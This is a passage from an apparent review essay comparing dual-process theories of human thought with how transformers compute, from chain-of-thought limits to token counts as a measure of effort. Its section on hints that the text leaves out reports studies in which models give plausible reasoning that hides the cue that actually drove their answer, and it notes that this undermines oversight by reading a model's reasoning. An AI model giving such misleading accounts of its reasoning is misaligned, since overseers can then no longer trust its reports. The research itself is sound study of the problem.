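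These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and they show what some setting of the weights could do, not what training will find. Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Networks that had to answer at once were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. Networks that wrote the running result after each rearrangement did well. The written steps also gave the networks more information during training, so the researchers trained another group to predict the running results without being able to read them back. That group also failed, so the benefit came from using the partial results. The group without access to its partial results did well on an easier task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, when the lists were of moderate length.

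Running many short computations in parallel does not replace running one long one. On problems like reachability, many short chains of reasoning may all stop before they reach the goal. *Let Me Think!* (2025) shows that on some problems of this kind, one long chain can perform as well as exponentially many short ones whose answers are put to a vote.

Exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot reach some answers, thus has a precise version for networks. If the assumption about TC0 is right, any given network will fail in one pass on cup problems beyond some length, but can still solve them by writing out steps. Below that length, one pass may be enough. The limit depends on the length of the problem, not on whether a wrong answer is tempting. Psychologists have mostly looked for exclusivity in short problems such as the bat-and-ball problem, which takes only a few steps of arithmetic.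 The theory gives no reason to expect exclusivity there, because nothing in it prevents a network from solving such problems in a single pass.

### Four forms of repetition

Networks can repeat their computation in several ways, which differ in what one round passes to the next and in how the process ends.

| Form | What carries over | What ends the loop | Does the time vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | The text so far | An end marker that the model produces, or a length limit | Yes |
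| Hidden-state loop | A list of numbers for each token | A preset number of rounds, or a test such as whether the output has stopped changing | In some models |
| Recurrent vision network | The activity of the units in each layer | A preset number of rounds, or a confidence threshold | Yes, with a threshold |
| Search guided by a network | A tree of possible future positions with their scores | A limit on time or on positions examined | Yes, if the program manages its time |

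**Written steps.** Only the token chosen in a pass returns to the first layer. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next. Later passes can also use numbers that earlier passes calculated, but layer 40, for example, reads what layer 39 calculated for earlier tokens, so those numbers never get back to the first layer. A token carries enough information for the cup problem, where the ball has five possible positions, but it may not for a thought that is hard to put into words, such as the exact look of a face.

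A looped language model sends its hidden state, a list of numbers for each token, through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with 3.5 billion weights. It has two layers at the start, a block of four that repeats, and two at the end, so 32 rounds give it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. More rounds improved its answers on reasoning tests. The user can choose the number of rounds or let the model stop when its prediction hardly changes.

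Looping also saves weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that on several artificial reasoning tasks, a small stack of layers run repeatedly did nearly as well as an ordinary network of the same total depth, which has many times more weights. The paper also proves that a looped model can carry out a chain of thought internally. A ByteDance team that trained looped models called Ouro (2025) found that looping did not help the models store more facts but did help them combine the facts they had. Similarly, thinking longer may help a person solve a puzzle but not name a capital city they have never heard of.

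A loop can also merge swaps in parallel, which a written chain cannot. Each round updates the numbers for every token in the list, so a loop can merge 1,000 swaps in about 10 rounds, while a chain that follows the ball writes 1,000 positions. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this advantage as a strict separation when both methods get only a logarithmic number of repetitions. It also finds that written chains do better when randomness helps, as in estimating a quantity by sampling, because the choice of each token can be random.

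*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) presents a circuit that learns rules about which patterns may not occur next to each other. It applies them everywhere at once and repeats this until nothing changes, so it stops on its own. After training on 1,000 completed Sudoku grids, it had learned 98.6 percent of the 7,290 rules, and every grid it generated when running freely was valid. Because the rules don't depend on the size of the problem, the circuit can run for as many rounds as a larger problem requires.

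In the visual parts of the brain, many connections run sideways and backwards as well as forwards. Courtney Spoerer and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers with sideways (recurrent) connections, which let each layer process an image over several rounds, using its own earlier activity. Each network stopped as soon as its uncertainty fell below a threshold. Lowering the threshold made the network slower and more accurate, and at any setting it ran more rounds on harder images. Based on the number of rounds, the recurrent networks also predicted people's classification times for the same images better than the comparison networks without loops did.

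Repeated computation matches human timing better than a single pass of fixed length. But recognizing an animal in a photograph is intuitive by Evans and Stanovich's definition, because people do it without effort and cannot choose not to. A process can therefore be repeated, take a variable amount of time, trade speed for accuracy and still be intuitive, so repetition alone does not make it a counterpart of deliberation. The small network that Forst and Glöckner fitted to people's choices supports the same conclusion, since it settles over many rounds in both intuitive and deliberate decisions.

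**Search guided by a fast network.** Game-playing programs come closest to the hypothetical thinking that defines deliberation. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, uses a network that looks at a Go position once and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who is winning. A search program then explores what would happen after various moves. At each position in its tree it follows the move a with the highest value of

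Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, P(a) is the network's initial probability for that move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose the search has made 100 tries. A move with a probability of 40 percent and 60 tries gets a bonus of c × 0.4 × 10 / 61, or about 0.07c. A move with a probability of 5 percent and no tries gets c × 0.05 × 10 / 1, or 0.5c. The search will therefore soon try the second move, and if the results are good, it can end up choosing that move over the network's first choice.

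DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, and with search it had 5,185. DeepMind also used the results of the search to train the network. The search considers hypothetical positions, keeps them separate from the real one, and can replace the network's first choice of move. Psychologists attribute these abilities to deliberation in people. However, the chess network Leela looks a few moves ahead in a single pass, so networks can look ahead without repeated computation.

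### Deliberation as cycles of intuition

One theory of human thinking describes deliberation as nearly the same process as a language model producing a chain of thought. The philosopher Keith Frankish holds that deliberation is a "virtual system" that exists only through what intuition does, rather than a separate system in the brain. In his account, people deliberate by producing symbols, such as words, numerals or diagrams, on paper or in their heads. Intuition produces the symbols and reacts to them, and each symbol helps turn the original problem into a smaller one that intuition can solve.

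His example is long division. Someone who divides 952 by 7 does not know the answer at first. 7 goes into 9 once, which leaves 2. Bringing down the 5 makes 25, and 7 goes into 25 three times, leaving 4. Bringing down the 2 makes 42, and 7 goes into 42 six times. The answer is 136. A practised person remembers the answer to each small sum. They also rely on intuition to start the procedure, recognize each new sum on the page, and notice when there is nothing left to divide.

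Most deliberation uses inner speech or mental images in place of written figures. Frankish thinks this makes it hard work, because keeping images in mind takes attention and working memory. On his account, people can describe how they solved a problem because they were conscious of the symbols. The theory would also explain why brain scans do not clearly separate the two kinds of thinking, since deliberation uses the systems behind intuition along with those for memory, language and perception.

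Frankish agrees with De Neys that intuition can produce some answers that people normally reach by deliberating, perhaps because practice has made them automatic, but he denies that it can produce all of them. The results on transformers give an example of this middle position. A single pass can solve short cup problems but, if the standard assumption holds, not long ones, while a sequence of passes can solve both.

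*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* reverses the comparison by modeling people as language models. One network produces both short chains, which represent intuition, and long ones, which represent deliberation. The idea builds on a 2007 proposal by Cunningham and Zelazo that quick and reflective social judgments come from the same neural connections and differ only in how much time and reflection go into them.

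The paper uses this model to explain why a memory load disturbs deliberation. A long chain unfolds one step at a time in a limited mental workspace. Someone who is also rehearsing digits has to keep bringing them back into that workspace, which interrupts the chain each time. A short reply ends before the interruptions can do much harm. In one experiment that the paper cites, people under load kept their moral judgments but stopped producing rationalizations for them.

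The model can also explain why more thought sometimes makes people more biased. In a study of reasoning about politics, participants had to read a table showing whether crime had fallen in cities with and without a gun ban. The raw numbers and the ratios suggested different conclusions. In the paper's hypothetical example, someone who favours the ban calculates the ratios correctly, dislikes the result, and then spends several more steps finding reasons to distrust it. Each step follows plausibly from the text so far, including the political belief at the start. This is hard to explain on the standard theory, in which deliberation corrects intuition, but in this model a long chain of steps goes wrong if the first ones lead in the wrong direction.

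The theory of appropriateness is presented as capturing the difference between fast and slow thinking "by construction". It defines deliberation as a long chain, so the fact that deliberation takes more time than intuition follows from the definition and does not support the theory. Its explanation of memory load is a better reason to take it seriously, but Evans and Stanovich explain the same data with a second kind of thinking that needs working memory. The theories differ on whether there is a boundary between fast and slow thinking. The theory of appropriateness predicts a gradual transition, because a chain can have any length.

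### Designs with a separate second component

Other researchers build AI systems in which the two kinds of processing are separate parts. Grady Booch and colleagues proposed a design called SOFAI, for "Slow and Fast AI", in 2021. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), the fast solvers react using only past experience, and the slow solvers reason and search. A third part, the metacognitive agent, decides whether to call a slow solver based on the available resources, the solvers' abilities and past results, and the expected reward for a correct answer.

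The design has had some success. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) reports that, in a test of navigating a constrained environment, the combined system produced paths more like people's than either kind of solver did alone. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) applied the design to planning problems, and it solved a wider range of them than the leading planning programs, with an acceptable loss of speed and accuracy. These results show that combining fast and slow solvers is useful in engineering, but they are weak evidence about the mind, because an engineer can combine any quick method with any thorough one and expect some gain.

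In a later version, *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Both are transformers that write text one token at a time, and they differ mainly in how their developers trained them and how long they write before answering. The part that chooses between them is all that remains of the separate architecture.

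A stronger version of the proposal gives the second component a different kind of machinery. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules, such as a logic engine. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, suggest that psychology could help engineers to connect the two. They pair the theories with existing designs:

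- The sequential theory of Evans and Stanovich corresponds to a pipeline in which the output of a network goes to a rule-based program, or the reverse.
- Sloman's parallel theory corresponds to systems that run both parts independently and combine their results mathematically.
- De Neys's idea that intuition includes some logic corresponds to networks that solve mathematics or chess problems on their own.

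Gronchi and Perini acknowledge that the last pairing creates a difficulty for the whole approach. If a network can solve structured problems without help, the purpose of the symbolic part is unclear. They also warn against copying human weaknesses, since a machine does not need to get worse under time pressure as people do.

Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, argues that the symbolic part is indispensable. He equates neural networks with intuition, because by their nature they extract approximate patterns from data, and symbolic systems with deliberation. His opening example is an AI assistant that adds up restaurant bills. It gets the small sums right but gives 66 for 6 + 58, as if it had learned only an approximation of addition. Nikankin and colleagues found this kind of approximation, a mixture of rough heuristics, inside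 the language models they examined.

This argument applies much better to a single pass than to a model that writes out its steps. A transformer that writes out enough steps can solve every problem in P, so it has the power to follow rules exactly. The complaint that language models cannot handle formal problems is also outdated, as the proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI show. A separate rule-based program may still use less computation and be more reliable, just as people use calculators for sums they could do by hand.

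*AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) puts the separation inside a single small network with two pathways. Psychologists have recorded the conclusions people draw from each of the 64 classic forms of two-premise argument, including how many people say that nothing follows. Anthony aimed to predict how these answers are distributed over nine possible responses, errors included. One pathway, labelled "intuition", has only 4 internal units. The other, labelled "deliberation", calculates five candidate states and combines them with learned weights. Both receive the same description of the argument, and neither receives the other's output.

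Anthony trained the network on four-fifths of the arguments at a time and tested it on the rest. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect.

| Network | Adjustable weights | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with one hidden layer | 2,505 | 0.71 |
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.73 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.82 |

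The deliberation pathway was reliably better than the intuition pathway, with the largest gain in predicting when people say that nothing follows. Its lead over the ordinary network was not statistically significant. However, "deliberation" is too strong a name for the pathway, which has nearly three times as many weights as the intuition pathway and runs once, without any loop. The comparison is therefore between a very small network and a somewhat larger one with a different structure. Anthony does not claim that the pathway reproduces the steps by which people imagine situations and look for counterexamples. The experiment shows that dividing up a small network in this way can improve its predictions, but it doesn't test whether a second kind of computation causes the improvement.

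### Memory that does not run out, and weights that do not change

Working memory limits deliberation in people. Its closest counterpart in a language model is the context, the text the model can read, which is far larger and does not fade. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a context can hold.

A fairer comparison is with a person who has pencil and paper. Someone who writes out a long division needs little working memory, because the page keeps the partial results. Frankish counts this as deliberation, so a model's large external store doesn't rule out a counterpart of deliberation. The store does change which problems are hard. Having to remember a string of digits disrupts a person's mental arithmetic, but it hardly burdens a model that can leave the digits in its context. A transformer is limited instead by its number of layers, which restricts how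 many steps it can compute between one token and the next. When a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue in later passes.

When a model reasons in written text, an early mistake stays on the page and the model reads it again on every later pass, whereas a person may forget a bad idea and start afresh. A hidden-state loop is more like working memory in this respect, because each round overwrites the previous state, although that state contains thousands of numbers for each token. The state is also much harder for an outsider to read than a chain of thought, though the written chain may not be what produces the answer.

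The other mismatch is that the same weights serve both modes. Each token in a long chain comes from the same kind of pass that produces an instant reply. If the two kinds of thinking must have separate machinery, then a language model that writes out its reasoning has only one kind, and AlphaGo Zero, which has a network and a search program, is a better candidate for having two. Evans and Stanovich's definition depends instead on whether a process needs a store of partial results and can work through suppositions. Li and colleagues' networks meet the first condition on the cup problem, because they failed without the written results and succeeded with them. The cup problem cannot test the second, since following a ball never requires supposing anything untrue.

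## Whether written reasoning steps do the work of thinking

In Li and colleagues' small networks, the reasoning clearly took place in the written steps. It is harder to tell whether this happens when a commercial model writes a page about an ordinary question. The model might have had its answer after one pass and written the rest because training rewarded such text. If a chain of thought is deliberation, changing its steps should change the answer, and the chain should be longest on the questions that take people longest. Changing the steps does affect the answer on hard problems, but often not on easy ones. Chain length tracks human thinking time fairly well, but this is weaker evidence about how models think than it seems.

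### Tampering with the text

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Researchers can test in several ways whether the answer depends on these written steps.

| Test | Example | Sign that the text matters | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Stop after 340 and demand an answer | The answer gets worse | The missing steps may be easy enough for one pass |
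| Insert an error | Change 68 to 78 | The model answers 418 | A model that still answers 408 may have read the error and corrected it |
| Replace the text with filler | Put a row of dots where the steps were | The model fails | The model may never have learned to use dots |
| Plant a hint | Add that a professor believes the answer is 418 | The answer stays 408, or it changes and the text mentions the professor | A text can leave out the hint and still contain steps that the model used |

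Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut, corrupted and replaced a language model's written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). When part of the reasoning was missing, the model often changed its answers to algebra problems but hardly ever changed its answers to easy science questions. Writing dots in place of the steps was no more accurate than answering directly, so the extra passes through the network did not alone explain the benefit of writing out the steps. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

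In 2024, however, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers that solved two artificial problems after printing a row of dots and could not solve them without the dots. Each dot gives every layer one more place to calculate in parallel. But a dot carries no result back to the first layer, so it can't lengthen the sequence of steps as a written number can. Tokens can therefore help a model compute even when they mean nothing, and a sensible-looking chain of reasoning might help partly in the same way.

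Reasoning models write far more than those models did. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a 2025 study in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half of them barely hurt performance. Some of these steps may be redundant. A model that calculates 408 and then confirms it another way could lose either calculation without harm, although both were real calculations. The same is true of a person who works out a sum twice to check it.

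Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* examined when a model settles on its answer. The researchers trained probes, small programs that predict the final answer from the numbers inside the network while the model is still writing. Sometimes the probes could predict the answer long before the chain ended, while the model kept writing as if undecided. How often this happened depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 68 percent with little loss of accuracy.

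Text that a model writes after settling on an answer may still be useful. Bago and De Neys suggest that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem at once then deliberate to check their answer, and a model's remaining text could do the same. But a check has to be able to change the answer, and if a researcher can skip most of the remaining text with little loss of accuracy, that text seldom changed the answer.

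### Cutting thought short in people

Setting a deadline is the closest we can come to cutting a person's reasoning short. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, taught people how five lights on a machine were connected in a row. Each light either always matched its neighbour or was always in the opposite state. The participants practised on neighbouring lights until they made almost no mistakes. They then had to predict any light from any other, and half of the 162 people in the analysis had only five seconds for each prediction.

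The task has no tempting answer, since each light is on half of the time. Under time pressure, people's accuracy fell at every distance between lights, including for the pairs they had practised, and it fell slightly more for neighbouring lights. Prystawski and Goodman had expected people to still do well on neighbouring lights and to guess on distant ones, as they should if a deadline prevents step-by-step reasoning.

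They explain the result with a simple model. Suppose a person makes an error at each step with probability p. Two errors cancel out, because a light wrongly switched twice is back in its correct state, so the answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. Over n steps the probability of this is

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

With p = 0.1, a person is right 90 percent of the time about a neighbouring light and about 70 percent of the time about a light four steps away. With p = 0.25, the figures are 75 and 53 percent. The deadline seems to have raised p without removing any steps.

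Prystawski and Goodman reproduced this pattern with small eight-layer transformers. The models wrote out every step, but the researchers took each prediction from an earlier layer (an intermediate-layer readout). A person in a hurry is thus more like a model that writes every step with less computation behind each than like a model whose text is cut in half. This fits the single-process view, but it leaves open what happens on conflict items, where a person in a hurry can fall back on a tempting answer.

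### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer by planting a hint in the prompt. The best-known example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They showed models a few solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asked the real question. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent on a set of 13 tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option and almost never mentioned the pattern.

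Reasoning models do only slightly better. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek 39 percent.

Critics reply that this test is too strict. Nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that the 2023 experiments refute only the extreme position that the answer depends on the written reasoning alone. Nobody should have expected that, since people's explanations don't work that way either. Nostalgebraist later called part of the post's account of Turpin's study confused, but kept the general conclusion.

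Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish an unfaithful text from an incomplete one. A network's computation runs along many paths at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave most of them out. On multi-step inference questions, many of the texts that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned the hint far more often when they were allowed to write more.

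Reasoning text that leaves out a hint the model used does not fully explain the answer, which is a serious problem for anyone supervising a model by reading its reasoning. The answer may still depend on calculations in that text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning text influenced the models' answers and that the models did not acknowledge this influence.

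### Justifying a choice that something else produced

People also give reasons that did not produce their choices, as Wason and Evans had inferred from the card task. In 1976 they gave people a ready-made solution to the task and asked them to explain why it was right. People readily gave reasons and were confident in them even when the solution was wrong.

Evans's theory counts building a case of this kind as deliberation. A model's argument for option (A) that never mentions the pattern of (A)s looks much the same. A chain of thought that fails the hint test can therefore still be a counterpart of deliberation, because human deliberation would often fail the test too.

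Some people take this reasoning too far. *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense*, a statistics blog post by Jessica Hullman (2026), describes an argument she sometimes hears from people who want to call what models do "thinking". They say it is unfair to demand accurate reports from a machine because people report their own reasoning badly. The comparison removes an objection but gives no reason to think that the written steps help produce the model's answer. Psychologists show that deliberation exists by using deadlines, memory loads and differences between individuals, not people's reports. For a model, the evidence has to come from tests that cut or corrupt the text.

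Another difference is that people in the 1976 experiment explained a solution they already had in front of them, whereas a model writes its reasons before its answer and then reads them. A model's rationalization can therefore push it further towards the option it is defending, even if something else first pushed it that way, much as in the example of the gun ban.

### Counting tokens like seconds

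Psychologists have long used response time as a rough measure of mental effort. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, PNAS, November 2025) compares people's response times with the length of a model's chain of thought. The researchers counted tokens instead of timing the model because its running time depends more on the hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

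The problems were of seven kinds, counting arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in words separately. The sizes below come from Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, who reused six of the tasks, and from Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, who reanalysed the grid puzzles. (This is a different Hu from the one who compared Springfield and Chicago layer by layer.)

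| Problems | Number of items | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in numerals and in words | 168 | 60 people |
| Arguments with two premises | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relations, such as inferring A > C from A > B and B > C | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgments of cause in short stories | 144 | 58 people |
| Grid puzzles, where a rule must be worked out from examples | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

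Within each kind of problem, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer chains of reasoning for the items that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 between tasks. At the average, each measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Comparing the seven kinds of problem with one another gave a correlation of 0.97. Arithmetic took people and the model the least effort, and the grid puzzles took the most. Five other reasoning models with public weights gave similar results.

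The correlations within tasks are better evidence than the more famous figure of 0.97, because the model has to distinguish harder from easier problems of the same type. The 0.97 figure rests on only seven points, and tasks as different as short sums and grid puzzles are easy to rank by difficulty.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar match when people and models chose the best explanation for some facts. In tests of implicit bias, people take longer to pair words that go against a stereotype. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on models, counting tokens instead of measuring time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 needed more tokens for pairings that went against a stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender, so the number of tokens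 a model uses does not always match human effort.

### Whether length measures effort or wordiness

A model might write a lot because it has learned a wordy style. If it wrote three times as much on every question, the correlation between the length of its writing and the time people take would not change. Comparing items within a task also removes the effect of any habit of writing more about one kind of problem than another, but not the effect of a habit of writing more about problems that merely look hard.

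Two comparisons suggest that writing long chains is not enough to make their length track human time. On the grid puzzles, Wang found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between human time and chain length in five reasoning models, but −0.05 in DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning models' training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on distilled models, which learn by copying a reasoning model's texts instead of trying to solve problems themselves. These models also wrote long chains, but their average correlation with human time was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they had copied.

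There is also evidence that the length of written reasoning can fail to match a problem's difficulty. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a task that involved both adding and squaring. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on the written steps of a maze-solving search program. The number of steps the program needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. The models often wrote very long chains for trivial mazes, and on unfamiliar mazes chain length was only loosely related to difficulty.

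Because these models learned by imitation, their failure is weaker evidence about models trained on problems with rewards for correct answers. It does show that writing out the steps of a procedure doesn't by itself make the length of the text a measure of the problem's difficulty.

### The letters in PNAS

In the first months of 2026, PNAS published three critical letters about de Varda's paper, with replies. Marin Dujmović objected that two systems, such as a bird and a car, can behave in correlated ways without working alike. Ivan Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about trivial questions such as 2 + 2. They concluded that the length of a model's reasoning may reflect a learned template rather than effort allocated to the problem.

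Y. Hu, apparently the same Hu who later tested the effort setting, wrote the letter most directly relevant to whether the written steps do the thinking. Hu suggests that the written tokens may be "performative scaffolding", which influences later tokens without representing the computation that produces the answer. If so, counting the tokens measures how much text the model wrote, not how much computation the thinking took.

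De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning texts can account for how much effort human thought takes without faithfully showing how a model reaches its answer. Similarly, a person who mutters while solving puzzles may mutter longer over harder ones, even if the muttering is a poor guide to how they solved them. De Varda had already told MIT News that models' reasoning often contains errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably takes place in an abstract, non-linguistic form.

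In their reply, De Varda and colleagues interpret the correlation only at the "rational" level. At that level, any system that faces the same problems and gains from solving them should put more effort into the difficult ones, whatever its mechanism. A student and a calculator program both need more steps for a longer sum. The correlation is therefore good evidence that people and models find the same problems hard, but weak evidence that they solve them in the same way. The two sides disagree less on this point than their letters suggest. Wang adds that people and models may find the same problems hard but still differ in how long they persist with the ones they fail.

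### Judging hateful posts

DeepSeek-R1 and similar models were trained on problems with checkable answers, so they might respond to difficulty only in such problems. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) used a task that has no correct answer. Each of 1,854 Americans saw 15 pairs of invented social-media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

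Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying the slurs. If one post contains a racist slur and the other contains no slur, a person can decide using that heuristic alone. If both contain the same slur, the person has to consider the topic, the author, the replies and the number of likes. All the posts had a similar length and format, and Davidson adjusted for slight variations in the number of input tokens, so question length cannot explain why some reasoning chains were longer.

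When the slurs were the same, people took 31 percent longer and the models wrote 51 to 306 percent more tokens. The correlation between human time and tokens was low for single decisions, but it rose as Davidson averaged over larger groups of similar pairs.

| Unit of comparison | Number of units | Correlation, six models | Highest correlation possible given the noise in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
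| Single decisions | about 27,000 | 0.15–0.19 | |
| Same slurs, topics and author identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Same slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

One person's time on one pair depends heavily on reading speed and distraction, and averaging removes this noise. But averaging over random groups of the same sizes left the correlation at about 0.14 to 0.19, so the rise comes from what the pairs in a group have in common. The high correlations therefore show that people and models respond similarly to the factor Davidson manipulated, not that a model's token count can predict how long a particular person will hesitate over a particular post.

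In five of the six models, chain lengths fell into two clusters, one short and one long, while human times formed a single cluster. The models' pattern looks more like fast and slow thinking than the human one does, but Davidson points out that one process applied to a mixture of easy and hard pairs could also produce two clusters.

To see what the extra text was about, three readers coded 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the topic of the posts in 95 percent of the cases with identical slurs and 78 percent of the others. They also mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were identical. This is what we would expect if Gemini deliberated when the quick cue failed, but Davidson concedes that a summary written after the fact could also be a rationalization.

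### Turning the effort up and down

If length measures effort, researchers should be able to test how changing the effort affects the match with people. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, has three levels of reasoning effort. In May 2026 Hu and Wang tested two of these models at each level on six of de Varda's tasks. The match hardly changed. The correlation between tasks was 0.89 at every level, and the correlation within tasks was positive for every combination of model, task and level, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91.

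This does not establish much, because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang state that an unchanged match is uninformative if the setting fails to change the length of the text. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors were about 0.42, meaning that the data were roughly 2.4 times as probable if the setting had no effect as if it had one, which falls short of the usual threshold for moderate evidence.

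Small differences in difficulty between sums are more informative. People are slower when a sum has three numbers instead of two, when the numbers have two digits instead of one, and when they have to carry. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying significantly slowed people on sums written in numerals but not on sums written in words, and the larger GPT-OSS model showed the same difference. A fixed, wordy template would not produce this pattern, but a learned rule for how much to write about each kind of sum could, and Hu and Wang think the models have such a rule. They compare it to a practised skill, which a person performs in much the same way with or without time to spare.

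*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found that a budget controls length only indirectly, so it measured the number of tokens that models actually used. A budget can stop a model from writing, but if Hu and Wang are right, the amount the model writes below that limit depends on what it learned in training. The paper then tested a prediction that does not depend on human response times. If more written reasoning works as deliberation is supposed to, models that write more should show less cognitive bias, but the results went against this. Poddar and colleagues' strict Qwen model had already shown that a long chain does not guarantee good logic.

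## What decides when to think longer

Reasoning models tend to write more on the problems that take people longer. Something in the model, or in the software around it, has to set that length. People have to sense that a first answer is not good enough and, later, that they have thought for long enough. A dual-process theory needs a mechanism for both decisions, and De Neys argues that most of the mechanisms psychologists have proposed cannot work.

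### How intuition could call for deliberation

One proposal is that people switch to deliberation when they notice that its answer differs from the intuitive one. With the marble trays, a person would notice that the large tray feels right while the ratios favour the small one. But if only deliberation can arrive at the small tray, the person must already have deliberated to notice the conflict. Adding a third system to detect the conflict does not help, because that system has nothing to compare until deliberation has produced its answer. Running both kinds of thinking all the time, as in Sloman's theory, removes the need for a switch but also loses the saving in effort that makes a fast mode useful. Finally, people might deliberate only when someone tells them to or when no answer comes to mind. De Neys grants that this is coherent, but it does not explain the people who solve such problems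 unprompted.

His own solution is that intuition makes the decision. It can do this if both answers come to mind intuitively, which is why he has to reject exclusivity. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1. If the strengths are I₁ and I₂, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where the bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold.

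Suppose the threshold is 0.7 (all numbers here are invented). If someone is drawn to the large tray with a strength of 0.9 and to the small tray with a strength of 0.2, their uncertainty U is 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3, so they take the large tray, perhaps with a trace of doubt. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9, so the person starts to deliberate. The first person also felt some pull toward the right answer but didn't deliberate, which would explain why people often feel less sure of a tempting answer and give it anyway. The formula also covers problems without a conflict. A single intuition with a strength of 0.8 gives a U of 0.2, and if nothing comes to mind, U is 1 and the person has to deliberate.

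Deliberation ends when it changes the strengths of the two intuitions enough to lower the uncertainty, U. If the second person works out that 1 in 10 is better than 9 in 100, the strength for the small tray might rise to 0.9 and the strength for the large one fall to 0.3. U drops to 0.4, and the person stops. Thinking can also raise U. If someone looks for a good reason to choose the large tray and finds none, its strength might fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The two intuitions are then equally strong, so U rises to 1 and the person keeps thinking.

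De Neys calls this a working model and points out a flaw in the formula. Two faint hunches with a strength of 0.1 each produce the same uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, although the faint conflict hardly seems worth the effort. One remedy he considers is to multiply by both strengths, U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂, which gives 0.01 for the faint pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But this fails in a case the original formula handled. When an entirely new problem brings nothing to mind, both strengths are zero, so U is now zero and the person would never start to think.

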